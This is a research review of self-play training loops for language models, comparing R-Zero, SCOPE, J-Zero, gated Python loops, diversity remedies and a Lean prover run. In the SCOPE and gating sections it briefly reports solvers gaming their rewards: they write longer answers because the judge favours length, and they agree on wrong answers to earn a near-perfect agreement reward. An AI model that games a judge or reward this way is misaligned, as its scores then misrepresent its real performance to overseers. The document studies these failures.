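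Some of the first-round gains come from learning the format for searching over several turns. To find out what the later rounds added, Kwan and colleagues took Qwen3-8B after round one and replaced either its searches or its answer-writing with those of the round-three solver. On questions that require linking several facts, the round-three searches added 3.6 points and the answer-writing added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, the searches added 0.6 points and the answer-writing added 2.7.

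They also froze the proposer after round one. Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 in the full loop. Its practice tasks had become too easy. Its average grade on them rose to 0.71, whereas in the full loop it stayed near one half.

Two other tests of SCOPE show that a loop can fail with little warning. One removed the checks that each task is clear and concerns its source article, and the proposer drifted towards generic tasks. The other removed a penalty for long answers, and the solver learned to write longer answers because the judge graded them higher. Both versions scored close to the full system through round two, then fell in round three to 37.4 and 32.8, below the untrained model's 37.7.

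Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge also sets a ceiling. Once the solver writes answers that the judge can no longer tell apart, they all receive similar grades and training has nothing to work with. J-Zero therefore trains the judge as well. A judge that learned from its own grades might only become surer of its mistakes, so the system uses pairs of answers whose order the researchers believe they know in advance:

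- **Solver against proposer.** Both answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- **Divided against direct.** The proposer splits a task into a few subtasks, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks grew harder. It preferred the combined answer in only 21% of pairs in round one, but in more than 50% in round four and 70% to 80% later. Most of the labels favoring the combined answer therefore trained the judge incorrectly at first.

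With the trained judge, Qwen3-4B improved in every one of ten rounds. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the model improved about as much for the first three rounds, then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge therefore accounts for under a fifth of the total gain on checkable tests and about two-fifths on open-ended tests. The judge also improved slightly on a separate benchmark for judges, mainly on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

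J-Zero relies on some human input, because its judge started as an existing reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Much of the early improvement may come from the solver picking up preferences that the judge had already learned.

### Reading the records side by side

The table shows the runs that have results for individual rounds. R-Zero's gains are in average mathematics score, SCOPE's are in average open-ended score, and J-Zero's are on tests with checkable answers. The gains are calculated before rounding when the papers give enough decimal places.

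| Loop and solver | Rounds run | Gain in first round | Gain in last round | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 3 | 5.5 | 0.6 | Wider average fell in round 3; the later rerun declined after round 2 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 3 | 4.2 | 0.9 | None |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | None |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | None |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 6.5 | 1.8 | None |
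| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | None |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 3 | 5.1 | 0.6 | None |
| J-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 10 | Positive (average 0.9 a round) | Positive | None |

In six of the seven three-round runs, the last round added less than the first. This is reasonable evidence of diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence about whether these loops saturate, because the runs were so short. Wang and colleagues reported a fifteen-round mathematics run that peaked in round four, so a researcher who stopped at round three would have recorded steady improvement.

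The length of a round also varies. The solver gets 20 updates per round in SCOPE and 15 in J-Zero. J-Zero's ten rounds total 150 solver updates, fewer than the 200 steps after which the larger Absolute Zero models were still improving. J-Zero's results show that a loop can continue past the point where R-Zero declined in the same team's tests, but not what would happen over several hundred updates.

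Small differences between rounds also call for caution, because the published tables for R-Zero, SCOPE and J-Zero give one number per round and don't show how much scores vary across training runs with different random seeds. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Huang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 49.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, while Chu and colleagues measured it at 45.4 on the same seven. The model was the same, so the 3.8-point difference must come from the testing, and it is larger than any gain R-Zero made after its first round.

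Chu and colleagues also stop each method when its average benchmark score starts to fall, and report the checkpoint just before the drop. This is a sensible way to compare the methods at their best, but using test results to decide when to stop probably inflates all the scores a little.

These results show that a model can improve on outside benchmarks without practising on any human-written tasks. They cannot show whether a solver has learned to do something new, because the scores mostly measure success on a single attempt. They also cannot show why a loop stalled, because that takes experiments that change one part at a time.

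### Qwen models and rewards that ignore correctness

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, which is a concern because Qwen models can improve even when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by about 29 points, and rewards for the majority answer by about 27. Random rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues link the difference partly to the Qwen mathematics models' existing habit of reasoning in something like Python code, which became more common even when the rewards carried no information.

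So a higher score in a Qwen model doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the content of its tasks. This matters most for R-Zero, where the solver improved while its labels became less accurate. It may also apply to Absolute Zero's large gain in mathematics from practice on code, since training could have brought out skills the model already had. The concern rests partly on analogy, because these loops used different Qwen models from the one in that experiment.

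Comparisons within a single model help show whether gains depend on the reward. In R-Zero, Qwen3-4B reached 48.1 after one round with a trained proposer and 44.4 with an untrained one. An effect that occurs whatever the reward should help both versions, so it can't easily explain the 3.7-point difference. The same reasoning applies to the comparisons with a frozen proposer in SCOPE and a frozen judge in J-Zero.

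Several teams also tried model families other than Qwen, usually with smaller gains. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B by 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen coder of similar size. But training the same Llama model on human-written mathematics problems raised it by only 4.5 points, so this model may respond less to reinforcement learning in general. R-Zero added 2.7 and 2.1 points to the OctoThinker models, compared with 6.5 and 5.5 for Qwen. J-Zero added only 1.1 points to Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over checkable and open-ended tests, compared with about 10 for Qwen3-4B. The J-Zero comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions before the loop began, while the Qwen model was a base model.

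SCOPE provides the best evidence against this worry. All three of its models were instruction-tuned, and OLMo gained 7.8 points, while the two Qwen models gained 5.4 and 10.4. Excluding the first round, when the solvers were still learning the search format, OLMo gained 2.7 points, not far below the Qwen models' gains of 3.4 and 3.9.

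## Controlled experiments on why loops stall or collapse

R-Zero's labels grew less accurate while its questions were also changing, so its scores alone cannot show why it stopped improving. Several teams have since changed one part of a loop at a time. Their experiments point to invalid tasks, repeated tasks and wrong labels as problems.

### Runs with and without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied invalid tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one kind of task from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The same model writes the programs. They varied three things:

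- The gate is on or off. When it is on, the Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice, and the program enters the training pool only if it finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. When it is off, any proposal in the right format enters.
- The solver makes sixteen attempts at each task. Its reward depends either on the interpreter's output (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) or on agreement, where an answer earns the share of the sixteen attempts that gave it.
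- The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate. The pass rate counts matches either with the interpreter's output or with the output that the proposer itself predicted.

They also built a matching version of the task in a small artificial language with two whole-number variables and fifteen operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. The language was not in the model's pretraining data. Every valid expression in it evaluates to exactly one whole number, whereas a Python program may, for example, print a set of words in a different order each time it runs.

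The table gives the accuracy of each of the seven combinations they ran on test tasks of the same kind.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own prediction | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
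| Off | Own prediction | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own prediction | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Untrained model | | | 14% | 53% |

With the gate on, the model learned in all three Python runs and also improved at finding inputs and writing code. Using agreement in place of true answers lowered the solver's score by only four points. All four Python runs with the gate off ended near zero, far below the untrained model.

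In the artificial language, removing the gate did much less harm. Solvers whose reward came from the interpreter stayed close to the untrained model, and only those with rewards based on agreement got worse. The test has 150 expressions, so each score has a sampling error of about four points. The falls to 38% and 18% are therefore clear, but the rise from 53% to about 61% with the gate on is less certain.

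Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried can replace the gate. This holds for Python, but they acknowledge that the artificial language itself partly replaces the gate, because its expressions can't have ambiguous answers. A loop seems to need tasks with a definite answer, and filtering with a gate is one way to get them.

### How a solver learns to agree on wrong answers

Suppose a program prints a set of words in an unpredictable order, and the solver's sixteen attempts give one order seven times, another five times and a third four times. With the agreement reward, these answers get 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25. The average over the sixteen attempts is 0.35, so GRPO makes the most common answer more likely and the other two less likely, whatever the right answer is. After enough updates, all sixteen attempts agree and each gets a reward of 1. The gradient from this task is then zero,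 so training on it can no longer change the solver's answer.

Pu and colleagues tracked the solver's agreement reward minus its true accuracy. In both ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, this gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps. The sixteen attempts nearly always agreed, so the training reward was close to perfect even though the answers were nearly always wrong. When the gate was on and neither role used the interpreter for its reward, the gap stayed near zero.

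A solver that earns its reward from the interpreter cannot have this problem, but without the gate it has another. The proposer writes programs whose output depends on random ordering, how decimals are displayed or side effects. The interpreter records only one of several possible outputs, so the solver's reward depends partly on luck. The proposer's reward may have made this worse, because Pu and colleagues' formula has no exception for tasks the solver always fails, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer earns nothing for those.

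When the solver earned its reward from agreement and the gate was off, a proposer with access to the interpreter's answers made the Python run collapse faster than a proposer without that access. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with the true answers writes cleaner programs, on which a solver can reach agreement more quickly. The true answers affect only which tasks the proposer writes, so they don't steer the solver towards correct answers.

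The evidence for this explanation is weak. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks speeding up the collapse. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer used the interpreter ended at 38%, well above the 18% reached when the proposer did not use it. It is safer to conclude that giving the proposer the right answers does not protect a solver that never receives them.

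### How many bad tasks a loop can tolerate

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested leaky gates, which let programs that failed the check into training with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They ran the Python loop at seven leak rates from 0 to 100%. Neither role's reward used the interpreter in these runs.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%.

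A broader average over several kinds of test hid this failure. At a leak rate of 40%, the average rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.9%, although the solver had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising. The average ended below its starting value only at leak rates of 70% and above.

The leak rate differs from the share of bad tasks in the pool. If half of all proposals fail the check and 40% of those still enter the pool, bad tasks make up 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) of it, or 29%. A proposer that writes mostly invalid programs would fill the pool with bad tasks at a much lower leak rate.

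Pu and colleagues compare their results with a theorem about noisy rewards on a fixed set of tasks, under which learning should still work at any leak rate below 100%. They suggest that a loop is more fragile because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, since the theorem concerns noisy versions of a true reward and this solver was rewarded for agreement. But the feedback they describe is plausible, and it does not occur with a fixed dataset.

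### Stable runs also stopped improving

The gate prevented collapse but did not keep the solver improving. In the Python run where both rewards used the interpreter, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on stored problems, and then stagnated. In the gated run where neither reward used the interpreter, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training.

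Pu and colleagues found that loosening the gate did not help get more tasks into the pool. The share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat at leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. They infer that the shortage came from too few tasks at the right difficulty for the solver, not from the validity check.

They also raised the leak rate to 5% after 150 steps with a strict gate, to test whether bad tasks do harm only early in training. This run's accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48%, compared with 69% for the strict run. A run with a 5% leak from the start had kept an accuracy of about 67%, so some of this drop may be chance variation between runs.

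Pu and colleagues attribute the stagnation to the proposer's limited ability to produce new problems, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. They did not test that remedy or a stronger proposer, so the diagnosis is still tentative.

### Tasks that only look new

A proposer can also keep supplying valid tasks that teach the solver nothing more. R-Zero tries to prevent this by reducing the proposer's reward for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in that penalty. It does not cover earlier rounds, so the proposer can return to old questions. It also compares only wording, so it misses questions that use the same method in a different story. For example, one question may give the total number of heads and legs among a farm's chickens and rabbits and ask for the number of rabbits. Another may give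 the total number of vehicles and wheels in a group of cars and motorcycles and ask for the number of cars, which requires the same pair of equations.

To compare methods, Li, He and colleagues have a coding model turn each question into a short Python function that solves it, with neutral variable names. An embedding model then converts the function into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar functions get similar lists. The system stores the lists from earlier rounds and reduces the proposer's reward by

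0.5 × max(0, s_max − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

where s_max is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question and s_mean is its average similarity to all of them. A question with values of 0.9 and 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the most it can earn for being at the right difficulty. The system also applies the comparison of methods within each batch, and old questions make up 30% of the solver's practice.

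Li, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated one of its three closest predecessors. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero but fell from 59% to 53% in their own system. These opposite trends are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are probably too high because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to count questions that use the same technique as duplicates and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt.

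R-Zero and R-Diverse each ran for five rounds. With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 in round three and dropped to 42.9 by round five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse's average rose every round, to 49.0, 50.1, 50.7, 51.6 and 52.6. With Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse rose from 49.2 to 54.2 in the first round and to 56.5 by the fifth. The first round supplied about two-thirds of R-Diverse's total gain with both models. Later gains were small but did not shrink steadily.

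Some of that smoothness is luck. In round four, Qwen3-4B's average rose by 0.95 points because its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult 30-question American school competition, jumped from 6 to 16. Its average on the other six benchmarks fell by half a point.

A test on the system's own questions gives better evidence that the solver continued to learn. Li, He and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. On the round-five questions, the untrained model scored 39%, the round-one solver 41% and the round-five solver 50.5%. All three answered the same questions, so the rise reflects the solver's ability and not a change in difficulty. R-Zero's solver had gained only two points between rounds one and three on R-Zero's round-one questions.

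### Covering more topics

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measures repetition by topic. Mishra used an embedding model to sort about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 clusters, then assigned each generated question to its nearest cluster. Questions from the untrained model fell into 89 clusters, and R-Zero's into 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost all asking for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

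The remedy pays the proposer more for topics it has neglected. Its reward for a question is

d × (1 + 5e^(−v))

where d is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and v is the number of recent questions in that cluster divided by the average across clusters. An unvisited cluster multiplies the reward by 6, an average one by about 2.8, and one with five times the average by only 1.03. The visit counts carry over between rounds. Each round also starts with a new proposer copied from the latest solver, in case the old one has become stuck in its habits.

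After four rounds with Qwen3-4B, the questions covered 107 clusters, and the solver scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, with an average gain of 2.6 points. On MATH-500, the new reward alone raised the score by 0.9 points, the new starting point alone lowered it by 0.5, and the two together raised it by 1.4.

The comparison with R-Zero has several problems. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a new run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match the scores in R-Diverse's table to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a new run. The reward also moves the target from 50% agreement to 75%, which could raise scores by making the majority answer more reliable, even without better coverage. The result also depends on tuning, since the MATH-500 score was below R-Zero's when the bonus weight was 1 or 8 instead of 5. The evidence that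 topic coverage collapses is fairly convincing, more so than the evidence that correcting the collapse helps.

### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's proposer got stuck even earlier. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average score on proposed questions rose from 50% to 86% with the four-billion-parameter model, and from 71% to 92% with the eight-billion-parameter one. The filter rejects any question with a score above 70%, so it now rejected most of them as too easy. The proposer changed little after that. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not reveal the problem.

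Dineen and colleagues mainly track variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct types of question a set contains. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero's first-round questions scored 40.0. The questions from all five rounds, pooled, scored only 42.2, so the four later rounds added about two types.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the tokens (the words and word pieces a model can write) for each batch the proposer produces, so the proposer cannot rely on a fixed template or a fixed set of substitutes. It never blocks tokens needed for formatting. With 25% blocked, the Vendi score for Qwen3-8B rose from 51.1 in the first round to 57.2 for all five rounds pooled. The questions also had about 35% more epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure.

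Blocking 25% of tokens raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark average from 39.4 with R-Zero to 43.8, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 38.3 to 36.5. The smaller model did better with 15% blocked, reaching 39.3. Larger models may be better at writing sensible questions without the blocked tokens.

The table compares the three remedies. Each team averaged a different set of scores, so only the gains over R-Zero are comparable, and only roughly.

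| Remedy | Solver | Rounds | R-Zero | With remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier methods | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 49.1 (after 3 rounds) | 52.6 | 3.5 |
| Memory of earlier methods | Qwen3-8B | 5 | 54.7 (after 3 rounds) | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| Reward for neglected topics | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 2.6 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 1.0 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 38.3 | 36.5 | −1.8 |
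| 15% of tokens blocked | Qwen3-8B | 5 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 1.7 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | Qwen3-8B | 5 | 39.4 | 43.8 | 4.4 |

Dineen and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds, which the other two teams did not report doing. Even so, about five-sixths of the 4.4-point gain comes from three competition sets with only 100 questions in total.

The R-Zero reruns also gave conflicting results, so it is too simple to say that R-Zero declines after round three. Li, He and colleagues found that the smaller model lost nearly all its gain by round five, while the larger one kept about 70%. Dineen and colleagues found the reverse, with the smaller model eight points above its untrained score and the larger one only half a point above. One possible reason is that Dineen and colleagues rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer, whereas R-Zero uses the solver's majority vote.

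### Whether variety helps when the answers are right

The proposers in Dineen and colleagues' experiments made many mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini solved the questions independently and agreed with 81% of the Qwen3-8B proposer's stated answers in the first round of ordinary R-Zero, but only 38% in the fifth. With 25% of tokens blocked, agreement fell from 62% to 32%. In one question, John has $50 and buys an ice cream for $10, and the proposer's answer is that he has $50 left.

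Vocabulary dropout made the questions more varied but the answers less reliable. It still produced more usable tasks, because many more questions were at the right difficulty. In the last round with Qwen3-8B, 1,408 questions passed the difficulty filter, and 325 of those had correct answers. With ordinary R-Zero, 510 passed and 163 of those had correct answers.

To test the questions separately from their answers, Dineen and colleagues took the fifth-round questions from both loops and kept only those whose answers matched GPT-5-mini's. They then trained a new Qwen3-4B on each set. The model scored 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on R-Zero's questions, and 41.3 after training on the more varied ones. This is the best evidence that variety itself matters, but each model made three passes through its set, so a larger set would also have meant more training.

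A four-billion-parameter solver scored 38.8 when paired with an eight-billion-parameter proposer, hardly better than the 38.3 it reached with a proposer of its own size. If a shortage of good tasks limits these loops, a larger proposer does not solve the problem by itself.

### How much true labels add

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied labels in isolation by replacing the proposer with a fixed set of Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that both of them are knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Anna would be a knight who had lied, so Ben must be a knave and Anna a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, which makes difficulty easy to control.

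The model answered each puzzle eight times and judged each answer sixteen times. In the standard setting, an answer counted as right if the model approved it in at least 60% of the judgments and wrong if the model rejected it in at least 60%. Training then made the answers marked right more likely relative to those marked wrong. Qi and colleagues also ran the same training with true labels for comparison.

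Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which solved 31.0% of test puzzles before training. The test puzzles had two to eight people. They tried four strategies:

- One round of training on puzzles with two or three people raised accuracy to 40.7%. With true labels, it reached 46.6%.
- In the second strategy, the model criticised its answers and rewrote them, and training used pairs in which a rejected answer became an approved one. This reached 42.2%.
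- Three rounds on the same puzzles reached 44.1%, with gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points.
- One round on puzzles with two or three people, followed by one on puzzles with four or five, reached 44.8%. With true labels in both rounds, it reached 53.3%.

Qi and colleagues describe the shortfall as 8 to 13 points, but the larger figure comes from comparing one round of self-labelled training with two rounds of training on true labels. When the number of rounds is the same, the shortfall is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

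True labels were more useful on the harder puzzles than on the easy ones. The model still reached 53.3% when it labelled the easy puzzles itself and received true labels only for the harder ones, but it reached only 48.0% when this was reversed. A model's own labels may therefore be good enough for tasks it has nearly mastered but poor for the harder tasks that would improve it further. This would be a problem for any loop that makes its tasks harder each round.

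The shortfall depended strongly on the model. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% with the rewriting strategy, almost equal to the 53.6% it got from one round with true labels. Gemma 3 1B gained almost nothing from its own labels. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own labels and to 30.6% with true labels. Size alone does not explain these differences, since Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but gained much less.

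Gemma 3 4B judged only 55% of answers correctly in a sample split evenly between right and wrong answers, where guessing would average 50%. After one round of training, it judged 72% correctly. Learning can evidently start from very weak labels, as long as they are right slightly more often than wrong.

Qi and colleagues also measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. It rose from 78.0% to 78.8% over three rounds, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 points. The model had become more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. They did not report pass@32 for the models trained with true labels, so this result does not show whether better labels would have let the model solve more puzzles.

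Gains were smaller on more open-ended material. After training on a broad set of mathematics and science questions, Gemma 3 4B improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems about tables. Doubling the training data to 40,000 examples brought little further benefit and lowered some scores.

### Competing explanations or successive limits

Invalid tasks, repeated tasks and wrong labels mostly limit a loop in different ways. Knights and Knaves puzzles always have a definite answer, so Qi and colleagues' experiments in effect had a perfect gate against invalid tasks. Models trained on their own labels levelled off below those trained on true labels, but they did not collapse. Pu and colleagues' gated Python solvers learned almost as well from agreement as from the interpreter. When tasks are valid, wrong labels seem to lower the level a solver reaches without destroying the abilities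 it already had. Even with valid tasks and true labels, the best Python run stagnated once new problems became scarce.

In R-Zero, the labels get worse while the questions become repetitive, so either problem could explain the decline. R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds with the same majority-vote labeling, which suggests that repetition caused much of the decline in that team's rerun of R-Zero. But changing the questions may also have made the majority vote more accurate, and Li, He and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

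Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Vocabulary dropout made the answers less accurate, and a stricter gate leaves fewer tasks to practise on. An experiment that varied the gate, the variety of tasks and the source of labels together could measure these trade-offs, but none of these teams ran one.

All the models these teams trained had between one and twelve billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were short questions with a single answer. Such experiments can still show that a mechanism exists. For example, Pu and colleagues changed only the gate and accuracy dropped from 67% to below 1%, so the gate is very likely the cause in that setting. The specific numbers are much less likely to hold in other settings. A leak rate of 40% or a plateau at step 440 probably depends on the model, the task and the reward, and the effects of self-labelling and vocabulary dropout already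 varied widely among these small models.

The results are also only indirect evidence about agents. Agents' environments can produce unreliable rewards in more ways than a short Python program can. For example, a terminal task can fail because of a slow network or a changed software package. A gate is probably at least as important for agents. A proof checker, by contrast, gives a reliable verdict on every proof, so a loop built on one can show more clearly how far the supply of useful tasks limits improvement.

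## A run of 200 rounds and its estimated ceiling

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a proof checker of this kind, and both theorems and their proofs are written as code. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues used Lean to run a loop for 200 rounds. The earlier loops that trained in separate rounds all stopped after fifteen or fewer.

Unlike the zero-data loops, this one has a fixed goal of proving 3,323 target problems. Bailey and colleagues started from a large public collection of problems that software had translated into Lean, and used two existing provers to discard the easy ones. One of these provers also tried to prove each statement's negation, which would show that the statement was false. GPT-5 mini then flagged others that looked unprovable. These checks can miss false statements, so even a perfect solver might not reach 100%.

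The solver, proposer and guide are three versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. The solver attempts the targets. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes one theorem that should be easier to prove and help with the target, and the solver attempts that too. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. Only the solver and proposer learn during the run.

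As a made-up example, suppose the target says that if three positive numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least 3. The proposer might write the version for two numbers, whose sum must be at least 2. The solver could learn a technique from this version that also works on the target, even though it has never proved the target and so gets no direct training signal from it.

### How the proposer earns its reward

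The proposer's reward for a theorem is a product:

reward = solve-rate term × guide's score

The solve-rate term is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The guide's score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

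The two-number theorem might get 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, which gives a score of 7 out of 8. If the proposer added several unrelated alternatives to the theorem's conclusion, joined by "or", the score would be zero. Because the reward is a product, the proposer could not make up for this by getting the difficulty right.

### What the fitted ceiling means

Bailey and colleagues mainly measured progress by the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once since the run began. This rate can't fall even if the solver forgets how to prove some targets, so they also tracked the solver's current pass@8 on the targets, which rose steadily.

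To estimate where the cumulative solve rate would end up, they fitted the curve

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the solve rate after C generations, where a generation is one output sampled from the model. R0 is the starting rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as C grows. Cmid is the number of generations at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

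Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had already tested this curve on ordinary reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), then continued the run to 100,000. Scores on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems closely followed the prediction, so the curve can forecast the effect of doubling the computation, at least in a stable run. But they state the curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, whereas a self-generated curriculum changes the data every round.

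They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. A fitted ceiling is therefore an estimate for one training setup, and is weak evidence of the most the model could ever learn.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for curves of this shape, but only as local approximations. In the paper's experiments, forecast accuracy varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

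Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, and the estimated ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. When they removed the last 30% of the run, the estimate fell by 1.6%. The estimate is fairly stable for this run, but neither check shows how much it would change if they repeated the run from the start.

These checks also don't show that the curve has the right shape. Every curve of this form has a ceiling, so the fit can estimate where growth stops but can't test whether it does. Curves with different ceilings can also look much alike over the observed range. The table gives two made-up examples that both start at 45%.

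| Generations | Ceiling 67% (B = 1, Cmid = 1 million) | Ceiling 70% (B = 0.78, Cmid = 1.4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| 1 million | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| 2 million | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| 4 million | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| 8 million | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 80 million | 66.7% | 69.0% |

The two differ by at most about half a point between half a million and 8 million generations, but they are more than two points apart by 80 million. A longer run would show which is right. Bailey and colleagues likewise treat their own estimates as an addition to long runs, not a substitute for them.

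### How much the loop solved

The baseline is the best of several versions of plain reinforcement learning, in which the same solver practises only on the targets. After 4 million generations, that run had solved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets, or 59.5%, leaving 1,346 unsolved. The self-play loop solved almost 10% of these in 8 million generations.

This is good evidence that the loop reached problems that plain training had missed, though the comparison favours the loop. The plain run scores zero by definition, because the set includes only problems it failed to solve. The loop also had twice as many generations. A second plain run with different random choices would probably have solved a few of these problems too.

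The fitted ceilings allow a fairer comparison. The loop's ceiling is 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the plain run's. They seem to mean percentage points, which would put the plain run's ceiling at about 60%. If they meant a relative 7%, it would be nearly 63%. The loop passed the plain run's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, but its total after 8 million generations was at most 63.5%, even assuming it solved every target the plain run solved. If the plain run's ceiling were 63%, the loop would therefore have almost stopped improving after round 80, which doesn't fit with its estimated ceiling of 67%.

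By the same calculation, at least 3.6 points of the loop's ceiling are extrapolation. The result for the first 80 rounds is more secure because it compares problems the loop solved with an estimate for plain training, and the plain run had almost reached that estimate.

The loop's advantage also took time to appear. Bailey and colleagues ran an earlier Lean system, *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), on the same targets. STP was designed to escape the plateaus of ordinary training by having a model write its own conjectures. The newer loop overtook it only after about a million generations, so STP would have come out ahead in a shorter experiment.

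### The comparison with a much larger model

In the run's best-known result, a model with seven billion parameters solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is nearly a hundred times larger. The larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one needed 6.3 million generations to overtake it, including attempts at synthetic theorems, or about 1,900 per target.

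The smaller model had also been training on these problems throughout, with Lean checking every attempt, while the larger one had no such practice. Even if each of the larger model's four attempts counts as 96 by the smaller one, to adjust for size, the total is only about 380. The comparison shows that a small model can solve many hard problems with enough training and search, but not that it became the better prover in general.

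All these results are for problems the solver trained on. That matters less in Lean than it would elsewhere, because the solver is never given a reference proof and the checker accepts only valid proofs. If the aim is to prove a particular list of theorems, solving more of the list is a success. But these results don't show whether the solver would do better on theorems outside the list.

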